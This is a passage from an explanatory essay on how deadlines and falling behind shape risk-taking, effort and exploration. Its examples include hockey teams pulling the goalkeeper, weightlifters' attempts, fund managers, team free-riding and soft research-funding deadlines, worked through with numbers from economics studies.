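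This response gets stronger as the deadline approaches. Suppose two sellers compete for a bonus for whoever has sold more by the end of the month. If both work normally, the difference between their sales over a month has a standard deviation of 1 unit. With a month left, an extra 0.1 units of sales raises a seller's chance of winning by 4.0 percentage points if the two are level and 2.5 points if the seller is one unit behind. With a quarter of the month left, the same extra sales add 7.9 points if they are level but only 1.3 if the seller is one unit behind. The leader also has less reason to work then, since an extra 0.1 units adds only 0.9 points to the chance of winning for a seller who is one unit ahead.

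A larger prize may not overcome a weaker player's discouragement. *To Fight or to Give Up?* finds that total expected effort does not necessarily rise with the prize or the players' abilities. It suggests splitting the contest into parts or giving the weaker player a head start. A similar effect often appears in contests made up of several battles (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

Falling behind can also leave too little time for further work to be worthwhile. In *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025), the winner has to make two breakthroughs before a deadline. The leader starts with one and the chaser with none. If the chaser hasn't made a first breakthrough by a certain time, they stop working, even though the contest is still open. Otherwise, they work until the end.

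For example, suppose each breakthrough takes a month of work on average and the prize is worth five months' costs. With no rival, the chaser should stop looking for the first breakthrough when 0.29 months remain, because too little time is left for the second. Against a leader who works until the end, the chaser should stop earlier, with 0.35 months left. Unlike the chemist, the chaser has no direct attempt to fall back on, so the best choice is to quit.

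In Chen and Liu's model, the leader is present-biased (they give too much weight to immediate costs) and puts off working until late in the contest. The organiser can announce the chaser's first breakthrough or keep it secret. An announcement makes the leader start earlier, which makes a second breakthrough less valuable to the chaser. The chaser therefore keeps going at least as long under secrecy as after an announcement.

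Whether a trailing contestant should gamble or quit depends first on whether any available move could close the gap. In Liu's example with equal average progress, halving the risky move's variability halves the gap at which the follower drops out, from 1.44 to 0.72. If the variability disappears, even a tiny lead makes the follower quit. The players in *To Fight or to Give Up?* have no riskier option, so they can respond only by changing their effort.

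Whether to stay in the race also depends on the cost of continuing. In Liu's example, halving that cost or doubling the prize raises the drop-out gap from 1.44 to 2.09. A hockey team in the last minutes of a game saves almost nothing by giving up, so even a small chance of a goal is worth pursuing, but a firm that must keep paying its researchers may do better to drop out.

An organiser who wants the follower to stay can change how the prize is divided. Liu extends the model so that the follower can also win, but at a lower rate. Suppose the leader wins at a rate of 0.4 a year and the follower at 0.1, and staying in the contest costs 1 a year. With a total budget below 4, the winner should get everything. With a larger budget, nearly equal prizes are better, because each contestant then expects to earn more than the cost of staying, so neither leaves.

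Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, find instead that when contestants choose both their effort and their risk, giving the whole prize to the winner maximises expected effort, whatever the shape of the effort costs. Liu's organiser wants a success as soon as possible, and the follower's only decision about effort is whether to stay, so the two results apply to different problems.

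### Pulling the goalkeeper

A trailing ice hockey team can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, which makes it more likely to score but lets the other team shoot at an empty net. *Pulling the Goalie*, by investor Clifford Asness and mathematician Aaron Brown, traces the move to a 1931 playoff game in which the Boston Bruins were losing 1–0 with a minute to play. Not every coach adopted it. At the 1980 Olympics, the Soviet coach, Viktor Tikhonov, kept his goalkeeper on the ice even though his team trailed the United States 4–3 for the last ten minutes.

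Asness and Brown calculated that a team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two goals down with 13 minutes left, according to iNFOnews' *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier*. Newswise reported that National Hockey League (NHL) teams did so with less than two minutes left, and often with only one minute left. Coaches have since moved a little toward the advice. Teams one goal down pulled their goalkeeper with an average of 73 seconds left in the 2013–14 season and 97 seconds left in 2020–21.

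A simple calculation shows why the best time is so early. Suppose each team scores 0.04 goals a minute with both goalkeepers on the ice. Without its goalkeeper, the trailing team scores 0.12 a minute and concedes 0.26. Suppose also that the team has lost if it concedes. Let q be its present chance of drawing level. A goal raises that chance to 1 and a goal against lowers it to zero, so the team should pull the goalkeeper when

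0.08 × (1 − q) > 0.22 × q,

which means when q is below 0.27. With the goalkeeper off for the last τ minutes, q is 0.12/0.38 × (1 − e^(−0.38τ)). It reaches 0.27 at about 4.9 minutes, so that is the best time to make the change.

| Goalkeeper off for | Chance of drawing level, starting with 4.9 minutes left |
|---|---|
| No time | 16% |
| The last minute | 21% |
| The last 2 minutes | 24% |
| All 4.9 minutes | 27% |

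A coach who waits until the final minute to pull the goalie gives up about six percentage points, and one who waits until two minutes remain gives up three. Asness and Brown recommend pulling the goalie earlier, partly because a team that concedes with six minutes left can still recover.

These calculations depend on scoring rates that researchers have observed mostly in the last two minutes. Coaches choose favourable moments to pull the goalkeeper, such as when their team has the puck and its best players are rested. The same rates may not hold over six minutes, because those players would tire and the other team could prepare for longer shifts against six attackers. Asness and Brown advise pulling the goalkeeper earlier than most published research does.

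More detailed models support flexible timing. *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play* accounts for the puck's location and assumes that a coach cannot change the decision until the next face-off, when the referee restarts play. For a team one goal down, a face-off near the opponents' goal moves the best time to pull the goalie three minutes earlier. In *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, Beaudoin and Swartz built a simulator that includes penalties and home advantage, and found good strategies that NHL coaches did not seem to use.

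Coaches may wait to pull the goalie because conceding a late goal into an empty net makes a comeback very unlikely, and everyone can see whose decision led to it. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* describes a general tendency to avoid a risk of immediate failure, even when taking that risk improves the chance of success. In other contests, people may favor risk instead. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) suggest that people who have heard many stories linking success with risk may come to believe that winning requires taking risks.

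It is hard to tell from game records how early a team should pull its goalkeeper. Teams that do it early are often in worse positions or need points more urgently. Also, a team that still needs a goal with one minute left has failed to score in the minutes before, so it may be weaker than a team that equalised earlier. A fair comparison of pulling early and pulling late would have to include every team that was a goal down with, say, six minutes left, even those that never pulled their goalkeeper.

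### The last shot in basketball

A basketball team two points down with time for one shot faces a similar choice. Suppose it makes half of its two-point shots and 32 percent of its three-point shots. The two-pointer is worth more on average, 1.00 points against 0.96, but it only ties the game. If the team has an even chance in overtime, shooting for two wins 25 percent of the time and shooting for three wins 32 percent. A team one point down should take the two-pointer, which wins half the time.

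The defending team knows this and can guard the three-point line more closely, which leaves more room for a two-pointer. If that lowers the trailing team's three-point success rate to 28 percent and raises its two-point rate to 60 percent, the two-pointer becomes the better choice, with a 30 percent chance of winning.

A low success rate on a trailing team's late three-pointers is poor evidence that the players chose badly. Defenders expect these shots, and players hurry many of them to beat the clock. Judging the choice requires a comparison with the other shots the team could have taken at that moment, which do not appear in the records.

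### Weightlifters who are just behind

Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can see the risk they choose separately from the result. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the final score is the sum of the best successful attempts at the two lifts. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the attempt succeeds but makes failure more likely.

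Athletes announced heavier weights as their rank fell from first to sixth. An athlete in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more than the same athlete would have attempted in first place, which is about half the average increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank further down the ranking, and after seventeenth place athletes took no more risk than the leader.

This pattern fits the idea that risk is most useful to someone close enough to catch up. As expected, the largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second, since the leader cannot move up, and between third and fourth, since fourth place wins no medal.

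The gaps between athletes also affected how much weight they attempted. Athletes close behind the one ranked above them and well ahead of the one below attempted 1.2 kilograms more than athletes with close rivals on both sides. Those far behind the one above and only just ahead of the one below attempted 1.2 kilograms less.

The main difficulty is that stronger athletes tend to rank higher and also lift more, so Genakos and Pagliero compared each athlete's attempts within a single competition as the athlete's rank changed. They also used statistical methods that allow for the influence of earlier results on both the rank and the next announcement. Simpler methods give a difference of 0.7 to 0.9 kilograms between first and sixth place, so the existence of the pattern is more certain than its size.

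The extra risk reduced success only slightly. Each additional kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about one percentage point, so an extra 1.8 kilograms would lower it by about two points. But at any given weight, the same athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first. This difference appeared only when the researchers compared each athlete's own lifts at different ranks, because in comparisons between athletes, the best athletes made the top ranks look more successful.

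Genakos and Pagliero think that leaders lift worse because of pressure. Success rates were also lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships, even among athletes who competed at both levels in the same year. Fatigue explained little. Someone who compared only success rates might therefore conclude that the athletes behind were playing safe, although those athletes were attempting heavier weights.

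Genakos and Pagliero also let the effect of rank differ between attempts, since athletes may react differently to their rank at different stages of a competition. But their main estimates combine earlier and later attempts, so they measure the effect of rank, not the effect of the approaching end.

### Fund managers at mid-year

Mutual fund managers also compete on rank, because investors tend to move money into funds that did well over the calendar year. A manager who is behind in June has six months to catch up. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies, by Brown, Harlow and Starks in 1996 and by Chevalier and Ellison in 1997, which found that funds with relatively poor results at mid-year became more volatile afterwards.

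*Ranking games and gambling* (Anderson, 2011) examines a contest in which managers can pick stocks or track the market. In equilibrium, the final results have a negative skew, with a few managers finishing far below the rest. One would expect this if managers who get ahead switch to tracking the market while those behind keep gambling.

The evidence that real managers behave this way is disputed. The early studies of mid-year behaviour used monthly returns, which give only a handful of observations for each half of the year. Busse repeated the test with daily returns in 2001 and found that the extra volatility among funds that were behind at mid-year disappeared. Even a real increase would not prove that a manager had chosen to gamble, because shares that have fallen sharply often become more volatile, and a fund that keeps holding them can become more volatile too.

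## Deadlines that are uncertain or set by someone else

A fund manager knows in June how many trading days are left in the year, but many people have to choose without knowing when their time will run out. Others have a deadline that an investor or employer chose in order to change their behavior.

### When the end could come at any time

Suppose the traveller's employer has a 10 percent chance of calling them home after each dinner. The hazard rate h is then 0.1, and the traveller can expect 1/h = 10 more dinners, counting tonight's. If the trip continues, they can expect ten again the next night, however long they have already stayed.

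A constant hazard rate has the same effect as geometric discounting. Tomorrow's dinner takes place with probability 0.9 and the next one with probability 0.81, so the traveller should choose like someone on an endless trip with a discount factor of 0.9.

The traveller always expects nine later nights, so the threshold stays at 0.76 for the whole trip, which is the restaurant formula's value for n = 1/h = 10. The traveller will probably still explore less as time goes on, but only because each new place has a 24 percent chance of being good enough to settle on. Someone who has not yet found such a place should keep looking, even on the night that turns out to be the last.

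A final phase returns if the hazard rate rises during the trip. Suppose the last night is equally likely to be any of the first 19. The trip still lasts ten nights on average, but the chance that it ends after a given dinner rises from 5 percent on the first night to 50 percent on the eighteenth. The traveller's expected remaining time therefore falls as the trip goes on, and so does the threshold.

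| Night | Last night is the tenth | 10% chance of ending after every dinner | Last night equally likely to be any of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 15 | – | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 19 | – | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The hazard rate can also fall. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to be on a short trip, with a 50 percent chance of ending after each dinner, or a long one, with a 5 percent chance. They expect 11 nights at first, but if the trip continues past the first dinner, they expect 13.8 more, because it is then more likely to be a long one. If their best restaurant so far has a quality of 0.78, they should go back to it tonight and start exploring later if the trip lasts. With a fixed end or a constant hazard rate, it never makes sense to put off trying a new restaurant if it will be worth trying later.

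The last direct attempt also depends on having a date to work towards. In the version of Carnehl and Schneider's model where effort is free and all three hazard rates are 1, a person with a belief of 0.5 in the old idea and a deadline of 2 should search for 1.31 units of time and spend the last 0.69 on the old idea. If the project instead has no deadline but could end at any moment, at a hazard rate of 0.5, the average time left is also 2, but the person should start with the old idea, work on it for 0.41 until their belief falls to 0.4, and then search. The order reverses because a quick solution is attractive when the project could end at any moment, while the value of finding an alternative never declines. Carnehl and Schneider note that their main result, including the final direct attempt, still holds for a random deadline that becomes more likely over time.

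### Saving for an emergency

An investor trying to reach a target faces the same difference between a known date and an unknown one. Under Browne's formula, an investor with half the target should hold more of the risky asset as the date approaches. Suppose instead that the bill could arrive at any moment, once in five years on average. Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026), in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, give the chance of being able to pay it as

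(x/b)^κ, with κ = h/(h + γ²/2),

where x is wealth, b is the bill and γ is the asset's average return divided by its volatility. For the asset in the earlier example, γ is 0.4 and κ is 0.71, so an investor with half the money succeeds 61 percent of the time. The plan that achieves this holds seven times the investor's wealth in the asset until the target is reached, whatever the date. Like Browne's plan, it assumes unlimited borrowing.

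Campbell and colleagues study a household that faces both kinds of deadline. An emergency costing about $30,000 occurs once every five years on average, and the household must pay for it if it can. Retirement comes on a known date. The household maximises the average of its chances of paying for an emergency and of paying for retirement.

Time makes a large difference to the retirement goal. A high-income household that starts saving at 25 with $100,000 has an average chance of about 0.85. One that starts at 50 needs about $1.07 million to do as well. The late starter also takes more risk once its wealth is well above the cost of an emergency. Setting money aside for the emergency makes it harder to invest for retirement. More frequent emergencies lower the average chance for households with little wealth.

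Even when a family knows the date its college bill is due, the emergency may come later. Campbell and colleagues show that the family should pay for college on the due date only if it values doing so at least as much as the protection against an emergency that it would lose. Being free to refuse also changes how the family invests beforehand. In one of their examples, a family starts with $36,000, expects to need $124,000 for college in 18 years and cares much more about the emergency than about college. One month before the bill is due, a family that may refuse to pay it keeps about 30 percentage points more of its wealth in risky assets than a family that has promised to pay if it can.

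### Why an investor might shorten a deadline

An investor who wants an entrepreneur to search for alternatives early, instead of making a false start, can influence this by choosing the deadline.

In Proposition 6, Carnehl and Schneider state that a longer deadline never shortens the opening attempt or the search. The table applies their formulas to the earlier numerical case, for an entrepreneur whose belief in the first idea is 0.9.

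| Deadline | Search begins after | Time set aside for search | Solution from a new idea | Any solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | None | 0% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 34% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.59 | 45% | 91% |
| 6 | 1.41 | 3.36 | 38% | 98% |
| 10 | 1.96 | 7.10 | 31% | 99.9% |

Shortening the deadline from 10 to 4 makes the entrepreneur begin searching much earlier and raises the chance that the solution comes from a new idea, but it lowers the overall chance of a solution by nine percentage points. An investor who cares only about success, and loses nothing by waiting, should therefore leave the deadline long. A shorter one makes sense if the investor also benefits from the search itself. Carnehl and Schneider give the example of customer research that helps the investor's other projects.

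A longer deadline raises the chance of success less than it could, because the entrepreneur spends part of the extra time on the opening attempt. When the deadline moves from 4 to 6, a third of the added time goes there. But even with a deadline of 6, saving all the direct work until after the search would raise the chance of a solution only from 97.8 to 98.4 percent. Further extensions add little mainly because few entrepreneurs still fail with a deadline of 6.

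How much the deadline matters depends on the entrepreneur's confidence. By Proposition 7, in this numerical case, an entrepreneur with a belief below 0.67 never follows an opening attempt with a search. One with a belief above about 0.89 starts with the first idea whatever the deadline. Between these values, the entrepreneur skips the opening attempt if the deadline is short enough, as in the earlier example with a belief of 0.75.

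The investor might instead want the first idea to succeed, perhaps to gain a reputation in a particular market. Carnehl and Schneider's Corollary 1 covers entrepreneurs who are not confident enough to make an opening attempt. The investor should give them the longest deadline at which they would still work only on the first idea. At a belief of 0.6, that deadline is 0.75, and the first idea succeeds 26 percent of the time. With a deadline of 4, the entrepreneur would turn to the first idea only after a long search had failed, and it would provide the solution about 1 percent of the time.

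Carnehl and Schneider predict that, among successful researchers, those with a moderate amount of time on the tenure clock may take longest, but this has not been tested. In the table's entrepreneur example, however, the average time to a solution, among entrepreneurs who find one, rises steadily from 0.76 with a deadline of 2 to 1.73 with a deadline of 10. A steady rise among real researchers would therefore not be enough to refute the model.

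### Partners who wait for each other

A deadline can also speed up work that people would otherwise leave to a partner. Suppose two partners each earn 10 if either of them solves a problem. A week's work costs a partner 2 and succeeds half the time. With one week left, both should work. Even if the other partner is working, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 2.5, more than the cost of 2. Each partner expects to gain 5.5 after subtracting that cost.

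With two weeks left, a partner who sees no success in the first week can still expect 5.5 from the second, so solving the problem in the first week adds only 4.5. If the other partner is working, a second attempt adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. That increase is now worth 1.1, which is less than the cost of the work. If both partners follow the same strategy, each works in the first week with a probability of only 22 percent. They solve the problem that week 21 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent when they have only one week.

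Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, analyse a team whose members don't know whether their project will succeed and cannot see how hard the others work. Each member has reason to work less and to put work off, because someone else may succeed in the meantime. Effort dwindles as time passes without a success, though it never stops, and larger teams take longer to succeed. Better monitoring does not necessarily help, but a deadline does, because it removes the later period in which a member could rely on the others.

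The deadline sometimes ends a project that the team should continue. In the two-partner example, shortening the deadline from two weeks to one makes the partners work sooner, but this loss outweighs the benefit, and each partner expects 5.5 instead of 6.0. Adding a third week would not help them, because neither would gain by working in the first week.

Partners may also hide their successes. In *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014), each partner knows only whether their own work has succeeded. Partners who have not succeeded rely on the other's efforts when the deadline is far away, and those who have succeeded keep quiet when it is close, so that the other will continue working.

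Secrecy can even produce too much exploration. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two people who take turns choosing whether to try a risky method, with no deadline. Suppose they give the method an even chance of being good. Each trial costs 1, and a good method pays 10 in one trial out of five. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best joint plan is to stop after seven failures. If both can see all the results, they stop after five, because each would rather learn from the other's trials. If results are private, a person who keeps trying may seem to have succeeded, which encourages the other to try as well. The two then make between seven and 14 trials before giving up, provided they do not choose at random. A deadline would correct too little exploration when results are public, but that correction is not needed when they are private.

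### More time for those who report progress

A researcher may spend a sponsor's money on something other than the research. In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, Green and Taylor (2016) study how the sponsor should set deadlines and rewards given this risk.

They start with a project that needs one breakthrough. While the researcher works, it arrives at a hazard rate of λ. The sponsor pays c a year, and the researcher can divert the money for a private benefit of φ a year, during which no breakthrough can happen. Everyone knows the project is sound, so a sponsor who could do the work alone would never stop. When someone else does it, the best deadline is

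T = (1/λ) ln((λΠ − c)/φ),

where Π is the value of the finished project to the sponsor. With λ = 1, c = 1, Π = 10 and φ = 0.5, this is 2.9 years. The deadline exists only to limit the researcher's pay. A researcher who finishes early gives up the chance to divert money until the deadline, so a longer deadline means that the sponsor has to pay more for success at every earlier date. In this example the reward falls from 1.95 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline.

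Many projects need two breakthroughs, and only the researcher may know whether the first has happened. A single deadline works badly for these projects. With a tenth of a year left, a researcher who still needs both breakthroughs has less than a 0.5 percent chance of finishing, so they stop working and divert the money. If the sponsor ended projects earlier for researchers who reported no progress, those without progress would lie. Green and Taylor mention a 2006 survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners had come across false reports.

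The solution is a soft deadline, in which the sponsor guarantees funding up to a certain date and then asks about progress. Researchers who report the first breakthrough get a fixed time to finish. Those who report none go on probation, during which the sponsor cancels the project at a constant hazard rate. If they report a breakthrough while on probation, they get the same fixed time to finish.

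With the numbers above and two breakthroughs, the guarantee lasts about 35 months and the time to finish is about 16 months. On probation, the project has about a 6 percent chance of ending each month. Because this chance stays constant, the researcher's prospects stay the same and it never becomes too late to begin. The researcher also keeps the full 16 months for finishing. A researcher who enters probation with no progress still completes the project 42 percent of the time.

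Researchers report honestly under this arrangement because the value of the fixed 16 months depends on whether they have made the first breakthrough. Someone who has made it has a 73 percent chance of finishing in that time and would not want to risk cancellation. Someone who hasn't could lie and divert the money for 16 months, but expects to do just as well by working on probation. Green and Taylor find that making reporting slightly burdensome, for example with time-consuming paperwork, can help the sponsor further. It makes lying less attractive, so the sponsor can allow more time to finish.

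### When people expect an extension

Green and Taylor assume that the sponsor can commit to cancelling. But in the two-breakthrough example, continuing the probation is still worth about 2.5 to the sponsor whenever the time comes to cancel, so a sponsor who could reconsider would keep paying. Real firms may often be in this position, since Zhang (2017) observes in *Deadlines in Product Development* that many development efforts are still worth continuing when a deadline ends them.

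If the researcher foresees an extension, the original rewards no longer work. To prevent stalling, the sponsor has to make finishing on time pay enough more than finishing late. For example, if the researcher on the project with one breakthrough expects a 50 percent chance of an extra year, in which they could divert money worth 0.5, failing to finish on time has an expected benefit of 0.25. The sponsor therefore has to add 0.25 to the reward at every date up to the deadline. In general, the addition is the chance of an extension multiplied by its length and by φ.

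In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for projects that suffer repeated setbacks. The contractor can invent setbacks, or delay reporting real ones, to hide a lack of work. The best contract includes a bonus for early delivery. After a late setback, the sponsor chooses by lottery between cancelling the project and granting the shortest extension that would allow the contractor to finish. A project can therefore run far past its schedule and still be cancelled. Feng and colleagues find that the contractor gets more time if the sponsor cannot commit to the lottery.

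A firm can also design a deadline to become more flexible. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) considers a firm that relies on an expert who knows more about the project than the firm does and wants to stay employed. If the firm can also learn from the project's output, it should start with a hard deadline and soften it as performance declines. Incentive payments should fall as the deadline approaches.

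An expected extension changes exploration even when nobody is shirking. An entrepreneur with a belief of 0.9 whose deadline is 4, but who is certain it will be extended to 6, should plan for 6 from the start. The opening attempt then takes 1.41 instead of 0.74, so the short deadline no longer makes the search start earlier.

An extension that is only possible has less effect, because a person can often wait to see whether it comes. Suppose the person in the one-trial example has reached the last scheduled period with p = 0.3. Running a trial now lowers the expected payoff for that period by 0.2. If an extension of at least three periods follows, the person would run the trial then anyway, so running it now avoids only a loss of 0.35 in the first extra period. Trying the unknown option now is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an extension is at least 57 percent, however long the extension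 would be.

### Staged funding in practice

Venture capital investors commonly pay in stages. Carnehl and Schneider cite a 1995 study by Gompers, which found that funding rounds last just over a year on average. They also cite a 2003 study by Kaplan and Strömberg, which found that some investors set milestones in advance, while others decide whether to continue when the next round is due. Rounds in that study were shorter when the investor and the entrepreneur knew equally little about the risks, such as future demand for an undeveloped product.

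Carnehl and Schneider suggest that investors shorten these rounds to encourage early customer research. A simpler reason could be that investors want to learn about a project before deciding whether to fund the rest. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes milestones, such as building a prototype, as a cheap way to do this. Milestones are most useful when a project is very uncertain, so investors could have reason to shorten the rounds of such projects even if this had no effect on how entrepreneurs worked.

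Research funders use deadlines that resemble Green and Taylor's soft ones. The ALS Association, which funds research on a disease of the nervous system, continues payments after a grant's first year only if annual progress reports are satisfactory. The US National Institutes of Health warns that a researcher may lose some funding if a report is extremely late, and the National Science Foundation reserves the right to withhold payments. Green and Taylor interpret this vagueness as a form of soft deadline, although none of these funders announces a random chance of cancellation.

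Green and Taylor also cite a 2010 study by Lerner and Malmendier, which found that research agreements more often include a right to terminate when the contract cannot specify the researcher's effort. This supports the idea that sponsors use the threat of stopping to prevent diversion, but we cannot tell from contracts alone whether the threat affects when researchers explore. A funder could test this by randomly assigning different review dates to similar projects and recording when each team first looked for an alternative to its original plan. It would also need to record which teams expected an extension, since those teams would be working to a later deadline than the one in their contract.
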